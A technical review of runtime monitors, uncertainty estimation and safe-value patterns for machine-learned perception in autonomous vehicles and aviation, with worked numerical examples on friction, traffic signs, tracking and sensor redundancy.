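Guérin and colleagues argue that recognising unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for catching wrong outputs, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. In one of their examples, brightening small photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard four correct outputs for every error it caught.

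They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using the known origin of each image, and tested it in 54 scenarios built from collections of small images, none of them driving scenes. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

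A novelty detector could catch a much smaller share of a model's errors on the road than in a test with many unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs are rarer on the road. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of familiar inputs and on every input from a new class. If half of all inputs are from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one input in a hundred is from a new class, it catches 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar inputs.

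In the runway experiment, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated landing images. The shares below follow from Dario and colleagues' results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Boxes in feature space | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
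| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the result is weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the monitors complement each other. The position limits and the image statistics picked out errors barely better than chance. The team had trained the detector only on images from inside the position limits, but it did almost as well outside them.

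The monitors behaved differently on corrupted images. With mild noise, the detector was wrong on 32% of images, but the monitor based on image statistics rejected nearly all the images, including the 68% the detector got right. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. The box monitor, which had been the most selective on ordinary images, caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the box monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using it.

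Keser and colleagues found a weak link between familiarity and accuracy on real roads. They trained networks to label every pixel in images of German streets, then tested them on images from India. At the 95% threshold, their best monitor would have rejected every Indian image. Yet one network's labelled regions overlapped with the true ones by 43.6% on average. Discarding all but the most familiar quarter of the images raised this average only to 49.4%.

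A monitor can also check for the features that a correct output depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an output if these features are missing from the network's hidden layers. The paper argues that an image can look normal and produce a confident output even when they are missing.

### When the monitor is also a learned model

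Many monitors contain learned components, such as an autoencoder, a pretrained feature network or a camera-based rain classifier. These can fail without warning, just as the detector they are meant to check can, so a safety assessor needs evidence about the monitor too.

Farhad and colleagues object to neural-network monitors because their inner workings are hard to explain, so their behaviour is hard to guarantee. They prefer statistical distances, which are easier to understand. This addresses the objection well for a few physical readings, such as speed, but for traffic-sign images they calculated the distances from the last layer of a neural network, so the monitor again depended on learned features. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify rule-based checks, but these cover only conditions that someone can specify and measure.

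Aslam and colleagues propose a second perception path that has no learned parts and takes over after an alarm. It groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape. This fallback limits the harm from false alarms because the vehicle keeps a basic view of its surroundings. It does not help when the learned monitor misses an unfamiliar scene, since the system then never switches. The team had not yet tested the switch.

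Engineers can also measure how often the monitor misses inputs it should flag, as they would measure the failure rate of any other component. If it flags all of 688 independent foggy scenes, its miss rate in such fog is below 1% at a confidence level of 99.9%. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, but engineers have no test set for threats that the analysis overlooked.

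## Combining uncertainty over time and across several estimates

A car approaching a traffic sign takes many images of it, and the system can combine the results into one output. Errors tend to repeat across these images because they all show the same sign through the same lens, in the same fog and glare. The simplest way to combine the images' uncertainties is to multiply them, but this makes sense only if the errors are independent. If an uncertainty wrapper gives each of ten images an uncertainty of 8%, multiplying gives about 10⁻¹¹, which is too low when errors repeat.

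The product is also the wrong measure for a majority vote, because it gives the probability that the model is wrong on all ten images, and the vote can fail when it is wrong on only six. Even if the errors were independent, the model would be wrong on at least six of the ten images about once in 24,000 approaches, nearly four million times as often as the product implies. When Groß and colleagues tested such a vote on traffic signs with simulated bad weather, it was still wrong in 3.69% of cases at the tenth image.

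### Product, minimum and maximum

Their study compares three simple rules for combining the uncertainties u₁ to u_n of n images:

u_product = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_n

u_min = the smallest of u₁, …, u_n

u_max = the largest of u₁, …, u_n

For three images with uncertainties of 8%, 3% and 12%, the product is 0.03%, the minimum 3% and the maximum 12%.

Taking the minimum uncertainty estimate avoids the independence assumption, and Groß and colleagues consider it valid as long as no single estimate is ever too low. In practice, a few estimates are too low, and the minimum tends to select them. It may also come from an image whose output lost the vote. The maximum is much less likely to be overconfident, but additional images can never lower it.

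### Extending the wrapper to image series

The timeseries-aware wrapper estimates the uncertainty of the vote. A buffer stores the outputs and uncertainties for the current sign. The system clears the buffer when the tracked location changes, which suggests a new sign. After each image, the vote selects the most frequent output so far, or the most recent of the tied outputs if there is a tie.

The wrapper then calculates four additional quality factors from the buffer. Suppose the model reads five images as speed limits of 50, 80, 50, 50 and 30, with uncertainties of 10%, 20%, 5%, 4% and 15%. The vote gives 50, and the factors are:

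- the share of outputs that agree with the vote, here 3/5;
- the length of the series so far, here 5;
- the number of different outputs, here 3;
- the cumulative certainty, which adds up 1 − u for the outputs that agree with the vote, here 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.96 = 2.81.

The rest works as in the basic wrapper, except that the decision tree also uses these factors and the errors counted at its leaves are errors in the result of the vote. Engineers don't have to model how errors in successive images depend on each other, because the count already reflects that dependence.

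### The traffic-sign study

Groß and colleagues added nine simulated defects to 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they took ten images from each series and drew realistic combinations of defects from 2.7 million settings based on weather records and road locations. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change during a series, so most causes of error lasted for the whole approach to the sign.

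The model misclassified 7.89% of the single images. With voting, the error rate averaged 5.57% over the ten steps and fell to 3.69% at the tenth. Part of the fall during a series occurs because the sign gets larger as the car approaches. Voting makes no difference for the first two images because ties go to the newer output.

The table compares ways of estimating the vote's uncertainty. The variance is 0.0526 in every row, and the resolution can be calculated from the study's published figures.

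| Estimate | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.0039 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.0490 | 0.0092 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | below 0.00001 |
| Timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product is far more dangerous than the maximum but has a better Brier score, because the Brier score squares the difference between the stated and observed error rates. If the stated uncertainty is almost zero and the true error rate is 3.69%, the penalty is only 0.0369², or 0.0014. The product also ranks outputs fairly well, since series with many doubtful images get higher values, and this resolution offsets part of the penalty. But about 99% of its unreliability is overconfidence. A system with a threshold of one in a million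 would accept the 10⁻¹¹ output. The maximum is even less well calibrated, but nearly all of its error comes from overestimating uncertainty.

The researchers also tried the four new factors in different combinations. On its own, agreement with the vote lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. Adding cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, and the other two factors gave no further improvement. The wrapper therefore relies mainly on agreement, which has the same weakness as agreement within an ensemble. If dirt makes a 3 look like an 8 in every image, the vote is unanimous and wrong. The leaf's error count includes such series, so u stays well above 10⁻¹¹, but agreement cannot distinguish them from correct unanimous series.

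For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper gave its lowest bound, u = 0.72%, at a confidence level of 99.9%. The basic wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases. The calculation again counts related images as independent cases. If each of the 392 calibration signs counted only once, the bound at that confidence level could not be below about 1.7%, even with no errors. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the separate test signs, so 0.72% was probably about right for these data, but the 99.9% confidence level is harder to defend.

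### Runs of errors

Voting across frames suits an object that stays the same, such as a sign. For a pedestrian who may step into the road, the number of consecutive misses matters more than the overall miss rate. At 30 frames per second, a detector that misses every tenth frame loses the pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second at a time. Another detector with the same 10% miss rate might miss 30 frames in a row, so the car would not detect the pedestrian for a full second.

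In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle while the errors in detecting that vehicle were varied. Detecting it in more frames prevented more collisions only up to about 75% of frames, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes that a safety argument include an explicit formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous sequences of errors. The formula has to vary with the conditions, because rain can cause a run of errors that would be rare in dry weather.

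### Tracking with uncertain boxes

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its position and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. For a single distance, with variance P for the prediction and R for the measurement, the correction is

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

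new variance = (1 − K) × P

Suppose the filter predicts 20 metres and the detector measures 22, both with a variance of 1. Then K is 0.5, the new estimate is 21 metres and its variance is 0.5. If the measurement has a variance of 4 instead, the estimate moves only to 20.4 metres.

The standard filter assumes independent measurement errors, so it can become overconfident in the same way as the product rule. Ten measurements of a stationary object, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, give a combined standard deviation of 0.32 metres if their errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is 0.74 metres.

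Most trackers used to give every measurement the same R, however blurred the object was. In 2024, two groups replaced this constant with an estimate for each box. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) estimates R from the spread of the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it keeps one box per object, which takes little extra computation. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of similarly dressed dancers, this raised a combined score for detection and identity from 53.8 to 55.8 but reduced the speed from about 32 to 27 frames per second. In very crowded scenes the original tracker tended to do better, possibly because candidates for neighbouring people overlap and distort the spread.

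*UncertaintyTrack* (Lee and Waslander, 2024) trained a detector to predict the variance of its bounding boxes. On BDD100K, the full method cut the number of times the tracker confused two objects by 19.4%, but false detections rose by about a quarter. Most of the improvement came from enlarging uncertain boxes before matching them. Using the predicted variance only in the Kalman filter slightly lowered tracking accuracy. With a weaker detector, the full method helped one tracker and made another worse.

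The two studies disagree about the filter, since Solano-Carrillo and colleagues got their largest gains there on most datasets. Lee and Waslander suspect that the box errors do not follow a normal distribution. They also found that the predicted distributions on BDD100K were narrow but often centred away from the true box. A filter given such a small variance puts too much weight on a bad measurement.

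Later trackers extended this idea. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) adjusts R to the quality of each detection. *PlugTrack* (2025) compares the filter's recent prediction errors with the uncertainty the filter estimated to decide when to rely on a learned motion predictor instead.

None of these results shows whether the tracker's final variance is correct. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) tested this on nuScenes by counting how often the true error exceeded a limit that it should exceed only 5% of the time. In the best version, it did so 24.6% of the time (29.4% for pedestrians). Tuning all the noise settings for tracking accuracy raised the rate to 93.8%, making the variance useless as a measure of risk, and improved the accuracy score only from 73.5 to 73.8. Engineers need to calibrate a tracker's variance against observed errors before a system uses it to set a safety margin.

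### Splitting a budget or propagating uncertainty

A safe distance usually depends on several uncertain quantities. In the platoon example, it depends on how far the leader travels while braking. When friction limits the braking, this distance is

v² / (2gμ)

where v is the leader's speed, μ the friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. The follower leaves too small a gap if it overestimates the speed or underestimates the friction.

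The designer can divide the acceptable uncertainty between the two quantities in advance. With a total of 0.1%, for example, each quantity could have 0.05%. This is safe however the errors are correlated, because Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the errors' separate probabilities.

Groß and colleagues, in their study of architectural patterns, point out that a fixed split wastes some of the budget. If the speed has an uncertainty of 0.01% and the friction 0.07%, the total is only 0.08%, but a fixed split would still reject the friction estimate because it exceeds its 0.05% share. Adding the two uncertainties at runtime would avoid this without assuming independence. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a related method that Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, which treats risk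 as a limited resource and optimises how much of it each constraint receives.

Alternatively, the system can propagate both uncertainties to the safe distance and apply the threshold only there. Take a leader driving at 20 m/s on a road with a friction of 0.7. If the standard deviations are 0.2 m/s and 0.02, the speed contributes an error of about 0.6 metres to the safe distance and the friction about 0.8 metres. For independent errors, the combined standard deviation is

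√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 metre

If the errors follow a normal distribution, limiting the uncertainty to 0.1% requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or 3.09 metres. With the equal split, each quantity needs a margin of 3.29 standard deviations, and the margins add up to 3.29 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 4.61 metres. Propagation therefore makes the margin about 1.5 metres smaller. Optimising the split would reduce the 4.61 metres by less than a centimetre, because the two contributions are similar.

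This saving depends on the independence assumption. If spray from the leader distorts the camera images behind both estimates, the system may overestimate speed and underestimate friction at the same time. With a correlation ρ between errors in these dangerous directions, the standard deviation becomes

√(0.6² + 0.8² + 2ρ × 0.6 × 0.8)

| Correlation ρ | Margin needed for u = 0.1% | Actual u with a margin of 3.09 m |
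|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.23 m | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 3.09 m | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.76 m | 0.55% |
| 1 | 4.33 m | 1.4% |

The fixed split's 4.61 metres is enough in every row. Propagation needs less, but only if the designer knows the correlation. Mistakes about the correlation also matter more when the target is strict. A correlation of 0.5 makes the true risk 5.5 times a target of 0.1%, but about 23 times a target of 10⁻⁵.

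*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) avoids passing probability distributions through the safe-distance formula because doing so could lose much of the benefit of a formal safety proof. It divides the operational design domain into small regions, such as an icy hill or flat dry pavement, and uses strict limits within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the system has selected the right region, so the component that recognises the region must be shown to be reliable. This approach also handles some of the correlation between quantities, because the choice of region sets the limits for all of them.

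### Errors shared between components

Redundant sensors raise the same problem. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind a BMW system for motorway traffic jams and gives a simplified example with three sensors. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

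Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence, then model dependencies. Rain, for example, shortens the detection distance and also makes the road slippery, so late detections and long stopping distances tend to occur together. Suppose each happens 1% of the time. If they were independent, they would coincide 0.01% of the time. But if both happen only in heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time, and each occurs independently during half of that rain, they coincide 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often. Estimating both probabilities separately for heavy rain would correct this underestimate if the system recognises the rain and no other shared cause remains.

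*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that separate camera and radar–lidar channels provide both redundancy and independence. That argument is reasonable for some faults, such as mud on a camera lens, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists others that can defeat redundancy. A software delay can corrupt data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can shift measured positions while every sensor appears to work normally.

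Even a weak correlation can remove most of the benefit. For two components that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

If two components each fail in 0.1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 makes this 11 times as likely. In experiments with handwritten letters and small photographs, the correlation between two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but using different architectures barely changed it. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so high confidence did not protect against shared errors.

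These were small networks on simple tasks, and two networks processing the same image have more in common than a camera and a radar do. The results show that designers have to measure the correlation in real vehicles, but they don't provide an estimate of it. To show that two components fail together at most once in a million cases, engineers would have to establish a correlation of about 0.001 or less. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, this takes roughly 3 to 14 million test cases, depending on the confidence level. Testing the combined system directly would take about 3 to 9 million cases without a joint failure, so proving independence saves little or no testing.

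## Four patterns that replace an uncertain value with a safe one

A system that has an uncertainty u for a perception output can act on u by changing the output. The component that uses the output, for example to calculate a following distance, can then stay as it is. *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) described one solution for handling uncertainty at runtime. A year later, Groß and colleagues derived four patterns, each of which adds a small component between the perception model and whatever uses its output. Conventional error handling treats an output as either right or wrong, which amounts to a u of 0 or 100%, while the four patterns also handle the values in between.

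The four patterns follow from two design decisions. The estimator can pass on a single value x with its uncertainty u, or a curve u(x) that gives the uncertainty of every value x might take. The acceptable uncertainty can be a fixed threshold, or it can depend on further information y about the situation.

| Pattern | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | x and u | Compare u with a fixed threshold | x if u is acceptable, otherwise the worst-case value |
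| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | x, u and y | Compare u with the threshold for situation y | x if u is acceptable, otherwise the worst-case value |
| Safety margin selector | the curve u(x) | Find the least cautious value whose u is within a fixed threshold | that value |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | the curve u(x) and y | Find the least cautious value whose u is within the threshold for y | that value |

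### The friction example

Groß and colleagues explain the patterns with their platoon example. They take the follower's safe gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules published in 2017:

d_safe = v_F ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. During that time the follower might still accelerate at a, and afterwards it brakes at b_F or harder. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance. The last term is the leader's braking distance, where b_L is the hardest braking the leader can achieve.

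On most roads, tyre grip limits b_L to gμ, gravitational acceleration times the friction coefficient. At 20 m/s, the leader stops in 31.9 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.64, a typical value for wet asphalt, but in 18.5 metres with 1.1, the physical maximum that Groß and colleagues assume. Underestimating friction is again the dangerous error, so the worst-case value is 1.1.

To keep the example simple, Groß and colleagues treat the leader's friction as the only uncertain quantity. They assume the system measures everything else exactly or sets it to its worst-case value, and they do not consider vehicles joining or leaving the platoon.

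### Accepting or overriding a single value

Suppose the friction on a wet road follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The true friction is higher than 0.64 half of the time, so the mean has an uncertainty of 50% for the failure mode "too low", and the uncertainty supervisor would always reject it.

The estimator therefore has to add a margin first. With a margin of 0.15, it outputs 0.79, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that the true friction exceeds this value is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. If the threshold is 10⁻⁵, the supervisor rejects this value too and outputs 1.1 instead.

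A larger margin passes more often but saves less distance each time. Groß and colleagues searched for the margin that minimized the average required gap across all their simulated situations. To pass at 10⁻⁵, a value has to lie 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviations in their simulation range from 0.02 on a perfect road to 0.075 on ice, which would require margins of about 0.09 and 0.32, so any single margin is a compromise.

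Frequent overrides are a practical problem with this design. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, a later overview from the same institute, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note that uncertainty is in many cases so high that a system would take remedial action too often.

### Selecting a value from a distribution

The safety margin selector receives the whole curve. In the example, u(x) falls from 50% at a friction of 0.64 to zero at 1.1. The selector returns the lowest friction whose uncertainty is acceptable:

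x = mean + z × standard deviation = 0.64 + 4.26 × 0.04 = 0.81

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of 10⁻⁵ in the upper tail. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, z is 4.75 and the selector returns 0.83.

The supervisor's friction value of 0.79 was only 0.02 too low, but the supervisor could replace it only with the worst case, 1.1, an increase of 0.31. At 20 m/s, the selector's value of 0.81 permits a gap 6.6 metres shorter than 1.1 does.

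The next table repeats the comparison for other roads, with the same margin of 0.15 and threshold of 10⁻⁵. The mean frictions follow the simulation by Groß and colleagues, as do the standard deviations for dry asphalt and ice. The other two standard deviations are illustrative.

| Road | Mean | Standard deviation | Selector returns | Supervisor receives | u of that value | Supervisor returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
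| Dry asphalt | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.95 | below 10⁻¹³ | 0.95 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 |
| Snow | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.13% | 1.10 |
| Ice | 0.14 | 0.075 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 3% | 1.10 |

With this margin, the supervisor improves on the worst case only on dry asphalt, where it is still more cautious than necessary. A margin of 0.18 would also get the wet-road value accepted, at 0.82, but would raise the dry-road value to 0.98.

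An estimator with the threshold built in could always set its margin to 4.26 standard deviations, and the supervisor would give the same results as the selector. Passing on the whole curve keeps the threshold out of the estimator, so designers can change the threshold, or let it vary, without modifying the perception component.

The same rule works for quantities other than friction. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) uses a very similar rule to choose the safety envelope, the zone that a vehicle must keep clear, so that the probability that the true envelope is larger stays within a risk threshold. The selector needs values that can be ordered from cautious to bold. With speed limits, for example, it could return the highest limit that is acceptably unlikely to exceed the true one. Object classes such as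 "cyclist" and "lorry" have no natural order, so a designer would have to define one from the harm that each misclassification could cause.

### Thresholds that depend on the situation

The two adaptive patterns use the same rules, but with a threshold that changes. Groß and colleagues suggest accepting more uncertainty at low speed, because a rear-end collision then does less harm. In their simulation, the threshold is 10⁻⁵ when a human driver is supervising the vehicle and 10⁻⁶ otherwise.

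On the wet road, the adaptive selector's output rises from 0.81 to 0.83 when the driver stops supervising, which lengthens the required gap by about 0.6 metres at 20 m/s. An adaptive supervisor with a margin of 0.18 lengthens the gap by more than 6 metres. Its value of 0.82 has an uncertainty of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so it passes when the driver is supervising, but without supervision the output rises to 1.1.

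Human supervision is a doubtful justification for a looser threshold here. Groß and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.1 seconds for an efficient automatic controller and 0.8 seconds for human-like reactions. At 20 m/s, the follower travels 2 metres in the shorter time and 16 metres in the longer. If the platoon keeps a gap designed for the controller, a driver who sees the leader brake hard can do little in time. Supervision helps more with slow problems, such as a gap that has been too short for a while. Supervision seems unlikely to make an error ten times less dangerous.

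Road-vehicle safety engineering already has a scheme for relating situations to safety requirements. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how engineers rate each hazardous event by exposure (how common the situation is, from E0 to E4), severity (up to S3) and controllability (up to C3, the hardest to control). They add the three numbers to get an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Events with a lower sum, or with a zero in any category, get no ASIL.

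This scheme has a loophole that lets an engineer lower the safety requirement without reducing the total risk. Suppose a collision in motorway driving scores E4 + S3 + C3 = 10. The engineer could divide motorway driving into hundreds of combinations of weather, speed and traffic, each rare enough for E2. Every combination would then score 8 and need only ASIL B. Even finer divisions could reduce the exposure to E0, which would remove the requirement.

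Groß and colleagues therefore quote a clause from part 3 of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which requires that the level of detail in the list of situations "does not lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". The standard covers malfunctions, and a learned model can give a wrong friction value without malfunctioning, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty thresholds. If driving is divided into a hundred situations that each make up 1% of it, and a designer allows an uncertainty of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶ in each one because it is rare, the average allowed over all driving is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the intended limit. A designer can justify a looser threshold if an error in that situation does less harm or is easier to control, but not on the grounds of rarity alone.

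Other researchers have proposed finer ways to take the situation into account. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) bases its risk estimate on the vehicle's motion plan. When a monitor detects a perception failure, the method constructs a plausible alternative version of the surroundings and compares the plan's risk in the two versions. The estimate depends on how much the error affects the plan, so a large error can count as low risk and a seemingly harmless one as high risk. SINADRA, a method from Fraunhofer IESE, uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate the risk of a behaviour from factors such as road layout, lighting and traffic rules. Groß and colleagues suggest that perception uncertainty could be another input to such a network. Both methods avoid a short list of hand-made thresholds, but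 they give a safety assessor a second complicated model to examine.

### Demands, abruptness and checking

The supervisor needs the least from an estimator, only a single uncertainty u. An uncertainty wrapper can supply u directly if engineers count how often the true friction in test cases was more than 0.15 above the estimate. The selector needs an uncertainty for every candidate value, which engineers can get from the same test cases by repeating the count for margins of 0.10, 0.11 and so on.

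Choosing from many bounds doesn't weaken the confidence level the way picking the smallest of several uncertainties does, provided the selector starts at the worst-case friction value and moves down until a bound exceeds the threshold. Raising the friction value never makes it more likely to be too low, so the selector can return an unsafe value only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true uncertainty crosses the threshold. The confidence level of a single bound covers that case.

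For each kind of road, both patterns still require about 691,000 error-free cases to show with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵. Assuming a normal distribution avoids most of this work, but the result then depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where few test results fall. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example, is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. If the friction followed it with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance of a friction above 0.81 would be about 0.135%, or 135 times the 10⁻⁵ threshold.

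The supervisor's output also changes much more abruptly than the selector's. With the margin of 0.15, it changes when the standard deviation on the wet road passes 0.0352. If the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 0.036, the output jumps from 0.79 to 1.1, and at 20 m/s the required gap immediately grows by 7.3 metres. A follower that drops back at 1 m/s needs about seven seconds to add this distance, and until then it is closer to the leader than the system considers safe. For the same rise in standard deviation, the selector's output increases only from 0.789 to 0.794.

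Blending the estimate with the default value would also remove the jump. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), a paper on planning from camera images, defines such a blend as well as a hard threshold. The blend mixes the perception model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which every state is equally likely. The weight on the model's probabilities falls as the model's uncertainty rises and is zero once the uncertainty exceeds 0.5.

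Such a mixture would be dangerous for a safety limit on friction. In the wet-road example, weighting the worst case by u would give 0.79 + 0.00009 × 0.31, which still rounds to 0.79, and the value's uncertainty would stay at about nine times the threshold. The selector's output also changes smoothly, but every value it returns meets the threshold, provided the curve is right.

The supervisor is the easiest pattern to check. It makes one comparison and either passes the value unchanged or returns a constant, so a tester can cover it with a few cases on either side of the threshold. For the selector, an assessor must also check that the curve never rises as friction increases and that it reaches zero at the worst case. The adaptive patterns also require a justification for every threshold and evidence that the system gets y right.

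These checks concern only the extra component, which is short and simple in all four patterns. Most of the safety argument rests on u. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) classifies runtime risk-management designs by how useful they make the system and how well engineers can assure them. It identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in usefulness. In the wet-road example, halving the standard deviation to 0.02 lowers the selector's output from 0.81 to 0.73, while loosening the threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowers it only from 0.83 to 0.81.

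### Conditions for using the patterns

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reviews designs for adding machine learning to aircraft. It treats the four patterns as variants of one, which it calls value overriding, and lists four conditions that Groß and colleagues do not make explicit.

One condition for using the pattern is that a safe worst-case value exists and engineers can establish it independently of the learned model. Fenn and colleagues consider this possible in principle for quantities that engineers can measure separately, model mathematically or simulate, so the pattern suits only some perception tasks. It works fairly well for friction but not for pedestrian detection, because a supervisor that assumed a person directly ahead would make the car brake whenever the detector was uncertain.

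The worst case also depends on what the value is used for. Overestimating friction is dangerous when calculating the follower's own braking, so the safe replacement there is the lowest value instead of the highest. A system that used one "safe" friction of 1.1 in both calculations would dangerously underestimate the follower's stopping distance. The system needs a separate u for each failure mode and a separate output for each use.

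Better knowledge of the worst case can sometimes make a runtime estimate unnecessary. Both the road and the leader's own brakes limit how hard it can decelerate. If the leader were a lorry whose brakes could never achieve more than 8 m/s², friction above about 0.82 would not help it stop faster. Its worst-case braking distance at 20 m/s would be 25.0 metres, and using the selector's friction value of 0.81 would shorten the gap by only about 15 centimetres.

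Fenn and colleagues also require the distributions used to choose replacement values to be valid and accurate. They think measurement, modelling or simulation could achieve this if engineers can determine the true values. The example with the heavier tail shows how accurate the distributions would have to be at a threshold of 10⁻⁵.

The condition that the uncertainty estimates be trustworthy is harder to meet, because a model can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs. For example, the follower's camera may show snow while the leader has already reached a cleared stretch of dry asphalt. The estimator outputs a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the selector returns 0.62. The leader's true friction is 0.80, so at 20 m/s the gap is about 7 metres too short. The supervisor with a margin of 0.15 happens to be safe here, since it rejects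 the estimate for snow and returns 1.1. A selector's advantage comes from relying more closely on the estimated distribution, which also makes it more vulnerable to errors in that distribution.

The last condition is that the system recognises the operating situation correctly. Fenn and colleagues point out that this is generally the perception problem itself, because the system would need assured perception to assure values that also come from perception. They allow that existing sensors may be enough in specific cases. For example, a car can measure its speed without a learned model. Weather and the behaviour of other traffic are much harder to determine.

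Misjudging the situation matters more when the thresholds are further apart. Suppose the correct threshold is 10⁻⁶, but the system applies a looser one in 1% of cases. If the looser threshold is 10⁻⁵, the average accepted uncertainty rises by 9%. If it is 10⁻³, the average is about 11 times the correct threshold. Designers who are unsure how well the system recognises situations should therefore keep the thresholds close together. This is not enough if the system tends to misjudge the situation and the friction at the same time, for example in heavy spray.

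### The fail-safe objection

Fenn and colleagues also object to the purpose of the patterns. They argue that accepting more uncertainty in return for performance violates the intent of the fail-safe concept that aircraft designers follow. One principle of that concept calls for margins that allow for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". A designer who reduces the margin would have to show that the system behaves acceptably at every smaller margin under all foreseeable conditions. They cite guidance from 1988, but the US aviation regulator, the FAA, kept the principle in the 2024 replacement, *System Design and Analysis*.

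On the wet road, the selector shortens the platoon's gap by 6.6 metres, which are unnecessary according to the friction estimate. But those metres also protected against other problems, including ones that nobody had analysed. At 20 m/s, they would have covered an extra reaction delay of a third of a second, caused perhaps by a slow computer or worn brake parts. The uncertainty u describes only the friction, so the threshold doesn't account for this lost protection.

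Fenn and colleagues add that small reductions can accumulate, particularly where many systems interact, as in air traffic management. Each reduction looks safe by itself, but together they can gradually raise the risk far above what anyone approved, which is known in aviation as practical drift. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the pattern in its current form is unlikely to be acceptable, especially for functions with high assurance requirements.

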